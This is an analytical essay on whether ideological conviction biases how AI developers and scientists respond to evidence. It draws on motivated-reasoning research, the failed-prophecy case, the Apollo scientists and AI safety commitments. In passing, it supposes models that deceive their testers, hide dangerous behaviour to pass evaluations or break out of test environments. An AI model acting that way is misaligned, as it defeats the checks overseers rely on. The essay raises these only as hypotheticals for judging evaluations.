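Psychologists have often tried to test whether loyalty biases how people judge evidence by describing the same study to everyone but switching its conclusion. In one experiment by Kahan, Americans took a short test of reflective thinking. Some then read that people who accept climate change do better on it, and others read that sceptics do better. People on the left rated the test as more valid when they read that those who accept climate change do better, and people on the right did the reverse. The usual inference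 is that political loyalty biased their judgement.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that this inference doesn't follow. Switching the conclusion changes both whether people welcome it and whether it fits what they already believed. Someone who already thinks that climate sceptics are careless reasoners has a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics do well. Tappin and colleagues make the same objection to experiments that keep the information fixed and switch which party endorses it. The objection also applies to a critic who notices that OpenAI's staff find reassuring studies more convincing than alarming ones. People who already thought the risk was low would do that even if they had no stake in the answer.

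Researchers can test whether people respond correctly to evidence by fixing its weight in advance. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand asked about 500 Americans how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word TRUE or FALSE, knowing that it would be right two times out of three. That is a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who began at 60% and saw TRUE should have ended at 75%. People who did well on a test of analytical thinking came closer to the correct answers and showed little sign of being more partisan. In an earlier study of the 2016 US presidential election, *The Heart Trumps the Head*, people gave more weight to news that favoured the result they wanted, whether or not they expected that result. The distinction between wanting and expecting is useful for AI because people who expect a catastrophe usually don't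 want one. If they accept reassuring news too quickly, wishful thinking is the likely cause, but if they accept it too slowly, they may be attached to their own forecast.

No real evidence about AI risk comes with an agreed likelihood ratio, and C might have reached its ratio of 1.5 honestly. Suppose C thinks there is only a one-in-three chance that the monitoring test is sound, and that an unsound test gives a bad result half the time whether or not the model is dangerous. A bad result is then 60% likely from a dangerous model and 40% likely from a harmless one, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Bago and colleagues point out that it can be rational to doubt a source that contradicts much of what you know. If a company had the same doubts about the test but began with a 2% probability that the model was dangerous, a bad result would lower its confidence that the test is sound to about 17%. If it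 began at 80%, the same result would raise that confidence to about 40%. Two such companies could come to disagree about the test without either being biased. To conclude that C was biased, we would need to know whether it had any reason to doubt the test before it saw the result.

Judging people's response to evidence by how they talk about it is also risky. Tappin and colleagues describe a study in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda showed women research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. The heavy coffee drinkers criticised the research more than the others did, but they also became considerably more worried about getting the disease. An AI company that attacks a critical report in public may be taking it seriously in private, and polite thanks for the report would not show whether the company took it seriously.

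Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tested for bias without needing to know the likelihood ratio. They used the fact that, for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the order in which facts arrive should not affect the final belief. In one experiment, people read arguments about real ballot proposals, and learning which party backed a proposal had no greater effect before the arguments than after them. In a second, people were assigned to argue for or against a proposal. Those arguing for it were about 7% more likely to support it than those arguing against it if they learned their side after reading the information, and nearly 12% more likely if they learned it beforehand. If the result carries over to companies, an engineer who has to make the case for releasing a model is at more risk of bias than one who merely believes in AGI,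 and the same goes for a campaigner preparing for a debate.

Outsiders can also look at the steps that led to a conclusion. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave AI systems identical medical data and varied whether the substance under study was alcohol, a COVID-19 vaccine or an unnamed exposure. The systems more often concluded that the substance caused cancer when they had already thought so, but honest reasoners with different priors might do the same. Evidence of motivated reasoning therefore had to come from how the systems did the analysis, and some searched harder or chose different methods depending on the label. Anyone with access to a company's records could similarly check whether it repeats alarming tests more often than reassuring ones. However, in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) treat how to identify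 motivated reasoning as an open question.

### Saying in advance what would change one's mind

If Company C had written down 4 before the test, it could not easily have settled on 1.5 afterward. Suppose every company had to state in advance how strongly a bad result would count and what it would do in response. Company B would write that it would stop after two such results but not after one, because it thinks rivals would do 92% of the harm anyway. Outsiders could then dispute the 92%. A company with an f below 0.05 would have to admit that no result would stop it.

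The same rule applies to people who want AI development to stop. If they would count a bad result as alarming, they have to count a good one as reassuring. With the 80% and 20% figures used above, a harmless model is four times as likely to pass as a dangerous one, so a pass should lower B's estimate from 20% to about 6%. It is fair to object before the test that a dangerous model could pass by hiding its behaviour, because this makes the test weak and means a pass proves little. Someone who thinks of this objection only after the model has passed is doing what C did.

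Vague commitments lose most of these benefits. One AI developer promised to pause if it identified a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", which lets the company decide afterwards what counts as sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recommends tying the promise to clear thresholds to prevent disputes about when to pause.

Clear thresholds carry a different risk, since someone has to choose them before knowing the relevant facts. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the risk each company may run, for example at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan tests a similar ceiling together with a one-year limit on delay. Without any protection, the risk by the end of development would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if a company put all its computing power into safety research, it would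 need at least 17 months to get below the ceiling. If that research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the company could not meet both the ceiling and the limit on delay.

A company may have good reason to revise a threshold. Its case is much stronger if it can point to something it has learned since committing to it, and if it announces the change before its models get close to the threshold.

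### Questions to ask of every case

Outsiders will almost never know a company's p, f, L and C, but they can often find out enough to narrow down the explanations. They should ask the same questions whether the company presents itself as bold or cautious.

- What did the company know, and when? This includes warnings that reached staff but not the people in charge, and tests that it could easily have run but didn't.
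- What would it have cost to act? Delaying a product that few customers want is weak evidence of responsiveness. Giving up a lead over a rival is much stronger evidence.
- What did the company do, and how fast? The best comparison is with what it had said it would do, and after that with what other companies did when they had similar evidence.
- What reason did it give? Doubts about a test concern the likelihood ratio, talk of rivals concerns f, and talk of cures and prosperity concerns C. The reason is more credible if the company also sticks to it when it is inconvenient. A company that dismisses a test when its model fails, and cites the same test in its publicity when the next model passes, is behaving like Company C.

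## Arguments that conviction dulls or sharpens attention to risk

It is often easier to find out what AI developers believe about AGI than how fairly they weighed a particular test result. Critics therefore tend to reason that people this committed must be discounting warnings, while others infer from the same beliefs that developers are unusually vigilant. Both arguments have several steps, some much weaker than others.

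### The argument that conviction dulls attention

The critics' argument, pieced together from Hao, Leahy and others, goes like this:

1. Many developers hold their beliefs about AGI as part of who they are.
2. People defend beliefs of that kind against evidence.
3. Developers expect so much good from AGI that it would outweigh almost any harm.
4. Developers therefore discount warnings.

Hao's reporting supports the step about identity, since she followed people whose beliefs changed dramatically after they joined OpenAI. But a warning about risk may not threaten that identity. These developers share the belief that AI will soon be enormously powerful. A model breaking out of its test environment is alarming, but it also suggests that they were right about its power. News that progress has stalled, or that their own company is a poor choice to build AGI, should be more threatening. The criticism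 that Hao says left developers "more impervious" was about stalled progress. If beliefs about AGI are part of developers' identity, we should expect them to resist the claim that their company can't be trusted with the technology much more than the claim that the technology is dangerous.

Some communities around AI also admire people who change their minds. On the rationalist forum LessWrong, for example, a person can gain standing by admitting a mistake. That should make members less likely to cling to a belief because it is part of their identity, although people who pride themselves on being open-minded may find it harder to notice when they aren't.

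The charge that conviction blinds developers to danger depends on a claim from psychology that people defend their convictions against evidence. The research behind that claim is weaker than its reputation suggests, as the second half of this section explains.

The promised benefits of AGI are an odd reason to ignore a risk of extinction, because extinction would destroy the benefits too. If AGI would put an end to death, delaying it by a year would mean about 60 million more deaths, or 0.75% of the world's 8 billion people. Someone who cares only about people alive today should still accept the delay if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also cares about future generations should accept it for a much smaller reduction, because extinction would prevent those generations from ever living.

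The same arithmetic gives developers little reason to prevent lesser harms when doing so would delay AGI. Suppose a product will kill a thousand people, and withdrawing it would delay AGI by a day. More than 160,000 people die on an average day, so a developer who expects AGI to end death could conclude that the product should stay on sale. Leahy's claim that utopia "justifies anything" is therefore most plausible for harms that fall well short of catastrophe.

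The step about defending beliefs is also in some tension with the step about benefits, since a developer who is sure that the good outweighs the harm has no need to deny the harm.

### The argument that conviction sharpens attention

The opposing argument also starts from what developers believe:

1. Some developers' convictions include the danger.
2. People look for what they fear.
3. Believers accept costs that others refuse.
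4. These developers therefore find more evidence of risk, and act on more of it.

Some developers clearly believe that AI is dangerous. Tsimerman announced his move to OpenAI after classifying the ways AI might kill everyone, and by Hao's account the most alarmed people at OpenAI led the decision to hold back GPT-2. Gebru and Torres would answer that talk of safety helps companies evade accountability, so a company's public statements of fear prove little. A developer who fears AI itself has a reason to test their own company's models, while one who fears that Google will get AGI first has a reason to hurry. Fear of Google is prominent in the emails from OpenAI's founding.

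The claim that people look for what they fear is the strongest part of the argument. An engineer who has never imagined that a model might deceive its testers won't design a test for deception, and will discover it only by accident. But fear can also make people avoid evidence, as when someone who dreads a diagnosis puts off seeing a doctor.

People who search hard will also raise more false alarms. Suppose one team runs 100 independent tests on a harmless model, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The team should expect about five, and if it is already frightened, it may treat them as proof of danger. A team that runs only two tests on the same model will probably get no alarms and may feel reassured, although it has learned much less. The number of alarming findings a company publishes therefore depends partly on how hard it looked, and a critic who simply counts them will be unfair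 to the companies that search most.

Some early OpenAI staff took large pay cuts to build AGI, but people who make sacrifices for a cause won't necessarily give it up when the evidence turns against it. Their sacrifices might even make it harder to stop, because stopping would mean they had given up the money for nothing.

### Different convictions and different risks

Both arguments can be right, because they are about people with different convictions. If conviction does direct attention, we should expect something like this:

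| What the developer believes | Evidence the developer is likely to notice | Evidence the developer is likely to discount |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will bring utopia | Signs that AI can cure diseases or make goods cheap | Harm to users; signs that few people will share the benefits |
| AGI may kill everyone | Deception by models; failures of control | Reassuring test results; present harms such as lost jobs |
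| The wrong people may get AGI first | Rivals' progress and carelessness | Lapses at the developer's own company |
| AI is an ordinary technology | Fraud, faulty products, biased decisions | Early signs that people could lose control of AI |

One person can fit several rows. A researcher might study deception because she fears extinction, and work at a leading company because she distrusts its rivals. She could be quick to spot a deceptive model but slow to accept evidence that her company's haste is making the AI race more dangerous.

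People who believe in extinction risk may neglect present harms without misreading any evidence. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice looks minor by comparison. If they also neglect present harms that would take little effort to fix, that suggests a blind spot rather than a considered priority, because putting extinction risk first gives them no reason to ignore those harms.

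Neglecting present harms can also be a mistake by the believer's own standards. If a company tries for months and still can't stop its chatbot from giving dangerous advice, that is evidence of how well it controls its models, and it should matter to anyone worried about controlling far more capable ones.

### When a prophecy failed

For decades the best-known evidence that people defend their beliefs against facts was *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers had secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin believed extraterrestrials had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the believers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God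 had spared the world because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had shunned publicity then contacted newspapers and tried to win converts.

Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that conflict. Someone who has given up a career for a prophecy can relieve the discomfort by admitting the mistake, which is painful, or by finding a reason the prophecy was right after all. New converts make that reason easier to believe. If AI developers behave this way, alarming evidence could make them more fervent.

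In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, the independent scholar Thomas Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' own notes, some of which an archive in Michigan had recently unsealed, and concluded that its central claims are false. Martin's group had been looking for converts for months before the flood was due. In August, her follower Charles Laughead, a physician, sent editors a letter about the prophecy. According to the book, apparently nobody published it, but a UFO magazine printed it in September and a second letter in October. Three days before the predicted flood, Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had "led to a great deal of proselytizing".

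The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, two believers spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to the door selling cemetery plots. The book treats this as part of a period when the group hardly recruited. On 18 December, after a first promised rescue had failed, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for an hour and a half, which the book presents as an example of the group's new energy.

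After the flood didn't come, the group soon fell apart. An observer who visited on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a flying saucer to pick her up physically. She taught for decades under another name, but Kelly found no defence of the prophecy, or of the message explaining its failure, in 24 volumes of her later teachings.

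The researchers had also intervened heavily in the group. Martin believed that Riecken was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers did not come, Riecken pressed members to admit that the prophecy had failed, mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead, who had just lost his job for promoting Martin's teachings, replied that he had given up nearly everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back in and said his doubts were gone. Martin then wrote the message saying that God had spared the world.

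Laughead's reply is poor evidence that sacrifice traps people in a belief, because he gave it to an observer he revered, who had begged him for reassurance. He might have spoken or acted differently on his own. Another observer invented a prophetic dream, faked messages from space for one of the members, and told a psychologist to halt a child welfare inquiry into the Laughead family. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that the researchers and their paid observers made up a third of the group's membership.

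Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, thinks the book was less wrong than Kelly says. He told The Debrief that the focus on recruiting was too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Some of Kelly's evidence supports Gulyas. Laughead told the UFO magazine that perhaps it was "our spirits that were lifted", which sounds more like an attempt to rescue the prophecy than an admission that it was false. He, his wife and Martin later studied alien messages together in Latin America. Kelly replies that by the book's standard only belief in the failed prophecy counts, since belief in UFOs was common in those circles.

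The group gave up the prophecy, but its three leaders kept the wider belief behind it. Kelly's further claim, that the psychologists knew their account was false, is harder to prove. The notes show that the psychologists left out recruiting they had recorded and hid how much they had interfered. But people attached to a theory can sincerely read ambiguous events in its favour, and the different treatment of the salesman and the sergeant could be an example.

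To act on a bad test result, an AI company has to give up only a narrow belief, such as that its new model is ready for release, and can still think AGI is worth building. Martin's group suggests that even fervent believers can quickly drop a narrow belief, such as a prophecy, when events plainly refute it. But a long run of bad results should eventually weaken the wider belief too, and the later careers of the group's leaders are a reason to doubt that it always will.

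Later studies of failed prophecies mostly did not find the surge in recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described. Among those Kelly reviews, a 1962 study of an apocalyptic Pentecostal group found no surge, and a 1983 study found that a Baha'i group lost members, conviction and enthusiasm. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruiting. Two influential reviews had nevertheless concluded that religious groups usually or often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that scholars can more easily find the groups that survived, and that two of five supposed survivors in one review had broken up immediately. But a movement can survive failed predictions, as Jehovah's Witnesses have survived several.

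### Cognitive dissonance in the laboratory

The theory of cognitive dissonance rests on more than the case of Martin's group. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), the dissonance researcher Cindy Harmon-Jones and a co-author point out that psychologists have since run thousands of experiments on it. In one, Christians who accepted as true an article denying that Jesus was the son of God later believed more strongly in his divinity. Harmon-Jones and her co-author add that the theory never predicted that believers would always become more fervent, or stay so forever.

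*When Prophecy Fails* (1956) predicted that believers would become more fervent after a failed prophecy only if they were deeply convinced, had taken steps that were hard to undo, and had one another's support. The belief also had to be specific enough for events to refute it, and the believers had to recognise that events had done so. Many AI developers probably meet the first three conditions. But no event next month could refute the belief that AGI will be good for humanity, so the theory, even if correct, would be little help in predicting how they treat an ambiguous test result.

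The largest test of dissonance theory so far used a standard experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. The theory predicts that those who feel they chose to write it will change their opinion to match, because they can't blame anyone else for what they wrote. People told to write it have an excuse and should change less. In a 1983 version with ten people in each condition, the effect was more than five times the typical size in social psychology.

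Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. Some participants had a choice about writing an essay against their own view, others had little choice, and a third group wrote a neutral essay. Having a choice made no significant difference to participants' attitudes, but people who argued against their own view moved towards the position they had defended, compared with those who wrote the neutral essay.

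Harmon-Jones and her co-author object that even the participants with little choice reported a moderate amount of freedom, so they may have felt dissonance too. They also cite reanalyses in which people who felt freer changed their opinions more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that participants with little choice felt even freer in nine earlier studies, which psychologists still counted as support for the theory. The strength of people's opinions might also explain the link between feeling free and changing one's mind, since people with strong opinions may feel less free when writing against them and be less likely to change them. Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't disproved the theory, but they give good reasons to distrust the older experiments, almost all of which had fewer than 40 people in each condition.

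The essay writers may have persuaded themselves with their own arguments. That would fit what Little and Nunnari found about people assigned to argue for a proposal, and it suggests that an engineer who makes the case for a release is at risk of bias even if she didn't choose the task.

### Loyalty and numbers

Identity-protective cognition is a more direct account of how group loyalty might distort a person's reading of data. The idea is that people interpret evidence in ways that protect their standing among those who share their values. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Dan Kahan and three colleagues tested this idea against the simpler explanation that public disputes about science arise because many people don't understand the science.

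The participants had to interpret a small table of results that was easy to misread. Suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns, and in 80 of 100 cities that didn't. A hasty reader sees that 200 is more than 80 and concludes that the ban worked, but the proportions, 67% and 80%, show that cities without the ban did better. Some participants saw a table about gun control, and others saw the same numbers presented as a trial of a skin cream.

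"Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" tested how well people interpreted data presented as results from either a skin cream trial or a study of gun control. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream problem. On the gun control problem, they did better only when the correct answer suited their politics, so the most numerate participants were also the most divided along party lines. If that result held for AI, researchers in the field, who are highly numerate, would be especially able to explain away results they disliked.

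Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, repeated the experiment with 2,355 Americans and added four more political topics. This time, more numerate people answered more accurately whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On gun control, the original topic, political loyalty clearly affected the answers of the less numerate half of participants but had no significant effect on those of the more numerate half.

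Other attempts to repeat Kahan's result have mostly failed too, though an Australian study reproduced it and a few others had mixed results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues asked 746 Western Europeans about immigration and did not find that the most numerate were the most polarised. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* reports no sign that politics affected the answers of 1,114 people who read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns.

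But Stagnaro and colleagues did find an effect of political loyalty. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The gap was still 8.1 points after the researchers controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the topic, so those beliefs don't seem to explain most of it. This supports a modest version of the critics' premise, that loyalty makes some people misread data. There is no good evidence that skill with numbers makes the problem worse.

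A small bias can matter a lot when everyone in a group shares it. Suppose 101 engineers independently judge whether some confusing data indicate a danger, and each has a 55% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a shared conviction lowers each engineer's chance by nine points, to 46%, the majority will be right only about 21% of the time. In a group with mixed convictions, the errors would partly cancel out. Engineers also talk to one another, which could correct the mistake or spread it. Still, the example gives companies a reason to have someone who doesn't share the conviction read the data too.

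The same bias could help people who fear AI spot real dangers. If the effect carries over from party politics, a team that expects its models to be dangerous will read alarming data more accurately than reassuring data, and a team that expects them to be safe will do the reverse. Nobody yet knows how large the effect would be among AI developers. These experiments tested members of the public reading unfamiliar tables in an online survey, whereas developers interpret data for a living and have colleagues who can check their work.

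## How scientists committed to a theory or a mission have treated contrary evidence

People in survey experiments have little at stake in their answers. Scientists who have spent decades on a theory, or years on a weapon, are more like AI developers because they have reputations to protect and colleagues who will notice if they change sides. Sociologists and historians have studied several such groups, in one case while the evidence was still coming in.

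### The norms of science

Most accounts of how scientists should treat evidence start from four norms that the American sociologist Robert Merton described in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who makes it (universalism) and share what they find (Merton called this communism). They should also put knowledge ahead of personal gain (disinterestedness) and withhold judgement until they have examined the evidence, even on subjects that others treat as sacred (organised scepticism).

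Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check a result and had reasons to do so, not because scientists were unusually selfless. If he was right, a scientist can be vain, ambitious or devoted to a cause without doing much damage, as long as someone else can repeat the work. At an AI company, the researchers' ideology would then matter less than whether people who don't share it can check their work.

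Aviles and Vertesi (2026) read Merton's norms as a prescription for how scientists should behave, written while the Nazi government was wrecking German science and driving out physicists such as Albert Einstein. If that reading is right, the norms are weak evidence of how scientists usually behave. A critic who finds that AI developers fall short of the norms should also ask how closely other scientists follow them.

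### The Moon scientists

Before Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, scientists had argued for years about where the Moon came from and whether it had ever been hot, without any rock they knew to be lunar. Ian Mitroff, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, saw that the landings would confront committed theorists with new evidence on a known date. He interviewed more than 40 of the missions' scientists four times each over three years, between landings. Griffith (1976), in *Are Moon Scientists More Interesting Than Moon Rocks?*, called the study "the first primitive before-after experiment in epistemology".

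In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, Mitroff reports asking the scientists which colleagues were most attached to their theories and least likely to give them up because of the Apollo data. They repeatedly named the same three people. They also tended to regard these three as the most outstanding scientists in the programme, and rated them as brilliant and creative as well as biased, aggressive and rigid. Over the three years, the group saw virtually no change in the positions these three held on theories long associated with them.

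That finding is based on colleagues' perceptions. The colleagues already considered the three stubborn, and many envied or disliked them, so they may have noticed every refusal to change position and missed some concessions.

Mitroff also asked each scientist directly, several times, how probable various theories of the Moon were. Mitroff and Mason (1974), in *On Evaluating the Scientific Contribution of the Apollo Moon Missions*, used information theory to measure how much the missions had changed the beliefs of 42 of them. Suppose a scientist thinks three theories are equally likely, and after a landing gives one of them 80% and the others 10% each. A standard formula puts the change at about 0.66 bits, where one bit is what you learn from seeing how a fair coin has landed. A scientist whose probabilities don't change scores zero. This measure is better than asking colleagues, but it doesn't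 show whether a scientist's beliefs changed enough, because that depends on how strongly the rocks favoured one theory. Mitroff based his statement about the three stubborn scientists on their colleagues' impressions, not on this measure.

The Moon rocks did not strongly favour any theory of the Moon's origin. The NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* cites a 1974 summary by the astronomer Robert Jastrow, who wrote that each of the pre-Apollo theories had at least one major defect. Scientists had expected the landings to settle the question promptly, but they did not. When evidence is about equally likely under each theory, a scientist who follows Bayes' rule keeps roughly the same opinion as before. Most planetary scientists now think the Moon formed after a body about the size of Mars struck the young Earth. That idea received serious attention only from the mid-1970s, so anyone who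 abandoned an old theory during Mitroff's interviews was probably adopting another wrong one.

Some of the older questions did get clearer answers, and at least one famous partisan became less sure of his view. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who is included in the American Institute of Physics archive *Ian I. Mitroff interviews with lunar scientists* (2008), had long argued that the Moon had never had a molten core. The Apollo 11 samples turned out to be igneous, meaning they had formed from molten rock. According to Time's *Selenology*, Urey, then 76, admitted that he could have been wrong.

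Urey changed his mind about the Moon's origin too, though more slowly. Urey (1966), in *The Capture Hypothesis of the Origin of the Moon*, discussed the theory that the Moon formed elsewhere and the Earth's gravity caught it. Eleven years later, Urey and O'Keefe (1977), in *The deficiency of siderophile elements in the Moon*, thought it logical to consider a rival theory, that the Moon came out of the Earth's mantle after the Earth's iron had sunk. Their reason was that the Earth's crust is short of elements that dissolve in molten iron, usually explained by iron carrying them down into the core, and the Moon is short of them too but has at most a very small core. Mitroff didn't name the three stubborn scientists, so we can't tell whether Urey was one of them.

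Nearly everyone Mitroff interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate scientist, and many thought commitment was a good thing. One said that without biased people, some sides of an argument would never be heard. Another said that only committed people would have the drive to overcome the physical and bureaucratic obstacles to collecting data on the Moon. The same scientist distinguished bias from cheating, saying that a good scientist will change a theory if most of the evidence goes against it, "but basically he's looking to defend it", and will unintentionally give less priority to awkward data. Mitroff acknowledged that some of these defences of commitment might be rationalisations.

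Mitroff concluded in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974) that scientists also live by the opposites of Merton's norms. The opposite of organised scepticism, for instance, is organised dogmatism, in which scientists believe their own findings completely and doubt everyone else's. In his view, science advances because committed people attack one another's ideas. But he still wanted limits on dogmatism, and warned in a passage that Davis (2007) quotes that if any norm were unrestrained, "science would probably collapse".

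AI developers resemble the Moon scientists in a few ways. Theorists dominated lunar science because until Apollo nobody could do experiments on the Moon, and the study of AGI risk likewise began with arguments about machines that did not exist. One of Mitroff's scientists admitted that he made public statements stronger than his beliefs because nobody listens to neutral ones. An AI executive who promises utopia, or a campaigner who predicts extinction, may be doing the same, so we should be careful about inferring conviction from speeches.

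But the rivals in lunar science had access to the same evidence. NASA sent pieces of the Apollo 11 samples to more than a hundred research groups in several countries, and a geologist who clung to a pet theory was soon challenged by others who had studied the same rocks. When an AI company tests an unreleased model, its own staff may be the only people who have it. Competitors would be glad to find fault with the model but can't examine it, and outside testers see what the company agrees to show them. Dogmatism is much less likely to be useful in this setting. It is also more harmful, because the question of the Moon's origin could go unanswered for another decade, but a company can't wait that long to decide whether to release a dangerous model.

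### Whether science has to wait for funerals

The physicist Max Planck thought that new scientific truths gain acceptance because their opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up familiar with them. As a young man, he had tried and failed to convince older physicists about the laws of heat. If Planck's principle, as people now call it, were generally true, there would be little hope of AI developers responding to evidence within a few years.

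*Planck's Principle* (1978), by David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested Max Planck's claim that new theories prevail because their opponents die rather than change their minds. Among 67 British contemporaries of Charles Darwin, younger scientists were slightly readier to accept that species evolve, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation. About three-quarters of the scientists had accepted evolution within ten years of *On the Origin of Species*. Age is a rough stand-in for commitment, since some old scientists had nothing invested in fixed species and some young ones had strong religious reasons to defend them. Still, most of these scientists changed their minds about something that mattered to them.

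In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars had lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. These outsiders' papers drew on different earlier work and were more likely to become highly cited. When they died, very few of the stars held posts that would have let them block rivals' papers or grants, so the more likely explanation is that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the field while its leader was alive.

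So Planck's principle may hold for fields even where it fails for individuals. The 452 scientists need not have dismissed any evidence, since other people brought less of it. An AI company whose founder or chief scientist is closely identified with one approach could have the same problem, even if nobody told staff to keep quiet.

The comparison fails for newcomers, because a biologist could enter a dead rival's field with an ordinary grant, while someone who wants to train a competing frontier model needs an enormous sum for computers. The timescales also differ. Ten years is quick for a scientific community to change its mind about something as large as evolution, but many AI developers expect AGI sooner than that.

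### Seventy-one teams with the same data

Historical cases can't show what the same scientists would have concluded without their convictions. A large experiment by Nate Breznau and colleagues seemed to come close to showing this. They gave many research teams the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for welfare programmes. Before starting, the team members said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or more relaxed. No two teams got the same set of results, and the estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive.

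Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, analysed 1,253 estimates of how immigration affects support for welfare, made by 158 researchers in 71 teams. They reported that teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support, and teams that opposed immigration tended to find that it lowered it. After they adjusted for the researchers' disciplines, skills and experience, the difference between anti-immigration and pro-immigration teams was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the estimates.

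According to Borjas and Breznau, ideology affected the results through the design of the analysis. Each team had to decide, for example, whether to count all the immigrants in a country or only each year's arrivals, which countries to include, and whether to combine attitudes to jobs, health care and other services into one score. Five such choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the two camps. Other participants graded the designs without seeing the results, and gave the highest marks to teams with moderate views. That may only mean the graders preferred conventional methods.

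Breznau's original team had looked for an effect of ideology and found none. Borjas and Breznau attribute the discrepancy to the earlier analysis holding the design choices constant. If ideology affects results through those choices, holding them constant would hide its effect, much as a study of whether smoking kills would find little if it compared only people with equally damaged lungs.

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the original numbers but did not reach the same conclusion. Without adjustments, politics and results were hardly related. The relation appeared when the analysis compared teams with the same mix of disciplines. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research* explains that this comparison excluded four teams because no other team shared their category. Those teams had 80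 results that went against the ideology hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl classified the disciplines in a way that brought these teams back, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Of the 84 versions of the analysis they tried, only the original and two close variants gave a significant effect.

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, reply that the alleged coding error is not an error and that their conclusions need no correction. Their first paper had said that the sample was small, with only nine anti-immigration teams. They had also run 883 versions of their own and found an effect in 88% of them. However, they counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one as strong less than 10% of the time, where the usual limit is 5%. *The new rule in economics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling,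 Causal Inference, and Social Science, points out that a table in their reply raises this limit to 20%. The first paper's main comparison between the two camps easily met the usual limit, though.

Calling the coding an error may be too strong. But the finding depends on how four of the 71 teams are classified, so for now the experiment gives no reliable evidence that researchers' politics shaped their results. It doesn't rule out such an effect either, because nine teams are too few to detect anything but a large bias. Two pairs of researchers took the same data, each chose hundreds or dozens of analyses they considered reasonable, and each confirmed what they had said before.

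Borjas and Breznau also describe an experiment that gives better evidence about how scientists judge other people's work. Norwegian researchers assessed an invented study, with the same design but different conclusions shown to different researchers. Those who saw a conclusion congenial to left-liberal views rated the design higher. Tappin and colleagues' objection applies here too, since a reader who finds a conclusion implausible has some reason to suspect the method.

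Nobody disputes how widely the original results varied, even though the teams were competent, had the same data and question, and had little at stake. Engineers testing an AI model for dangerous abilities have at least as many choices to make, such as which tasks to set, how many attempts to allow, and how hard to coax the model into trying. A company that wanted a reassuring result could probably reach one without doing anything a reviewer would call dishonest. Readers of the immigration experiment could compare all 71 teams' work, but a company usually publishes only one analysis, which it did itself.

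### Leaving Los Alamos, and staying

AI developers often compare themselves to the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Many of those physicists joined because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, which was an ideological motive in the sense used here. Leo Szilard, a refugee from Hungary, drafted the 1939 letter in which Einstein warned President Roosevelt of that danger.

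By the end of 1944, American investigators who followed the armies into Europe had found that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left that December. He is usually described as the only scientist who quit the project for reasons of conscience before the bombs fell.

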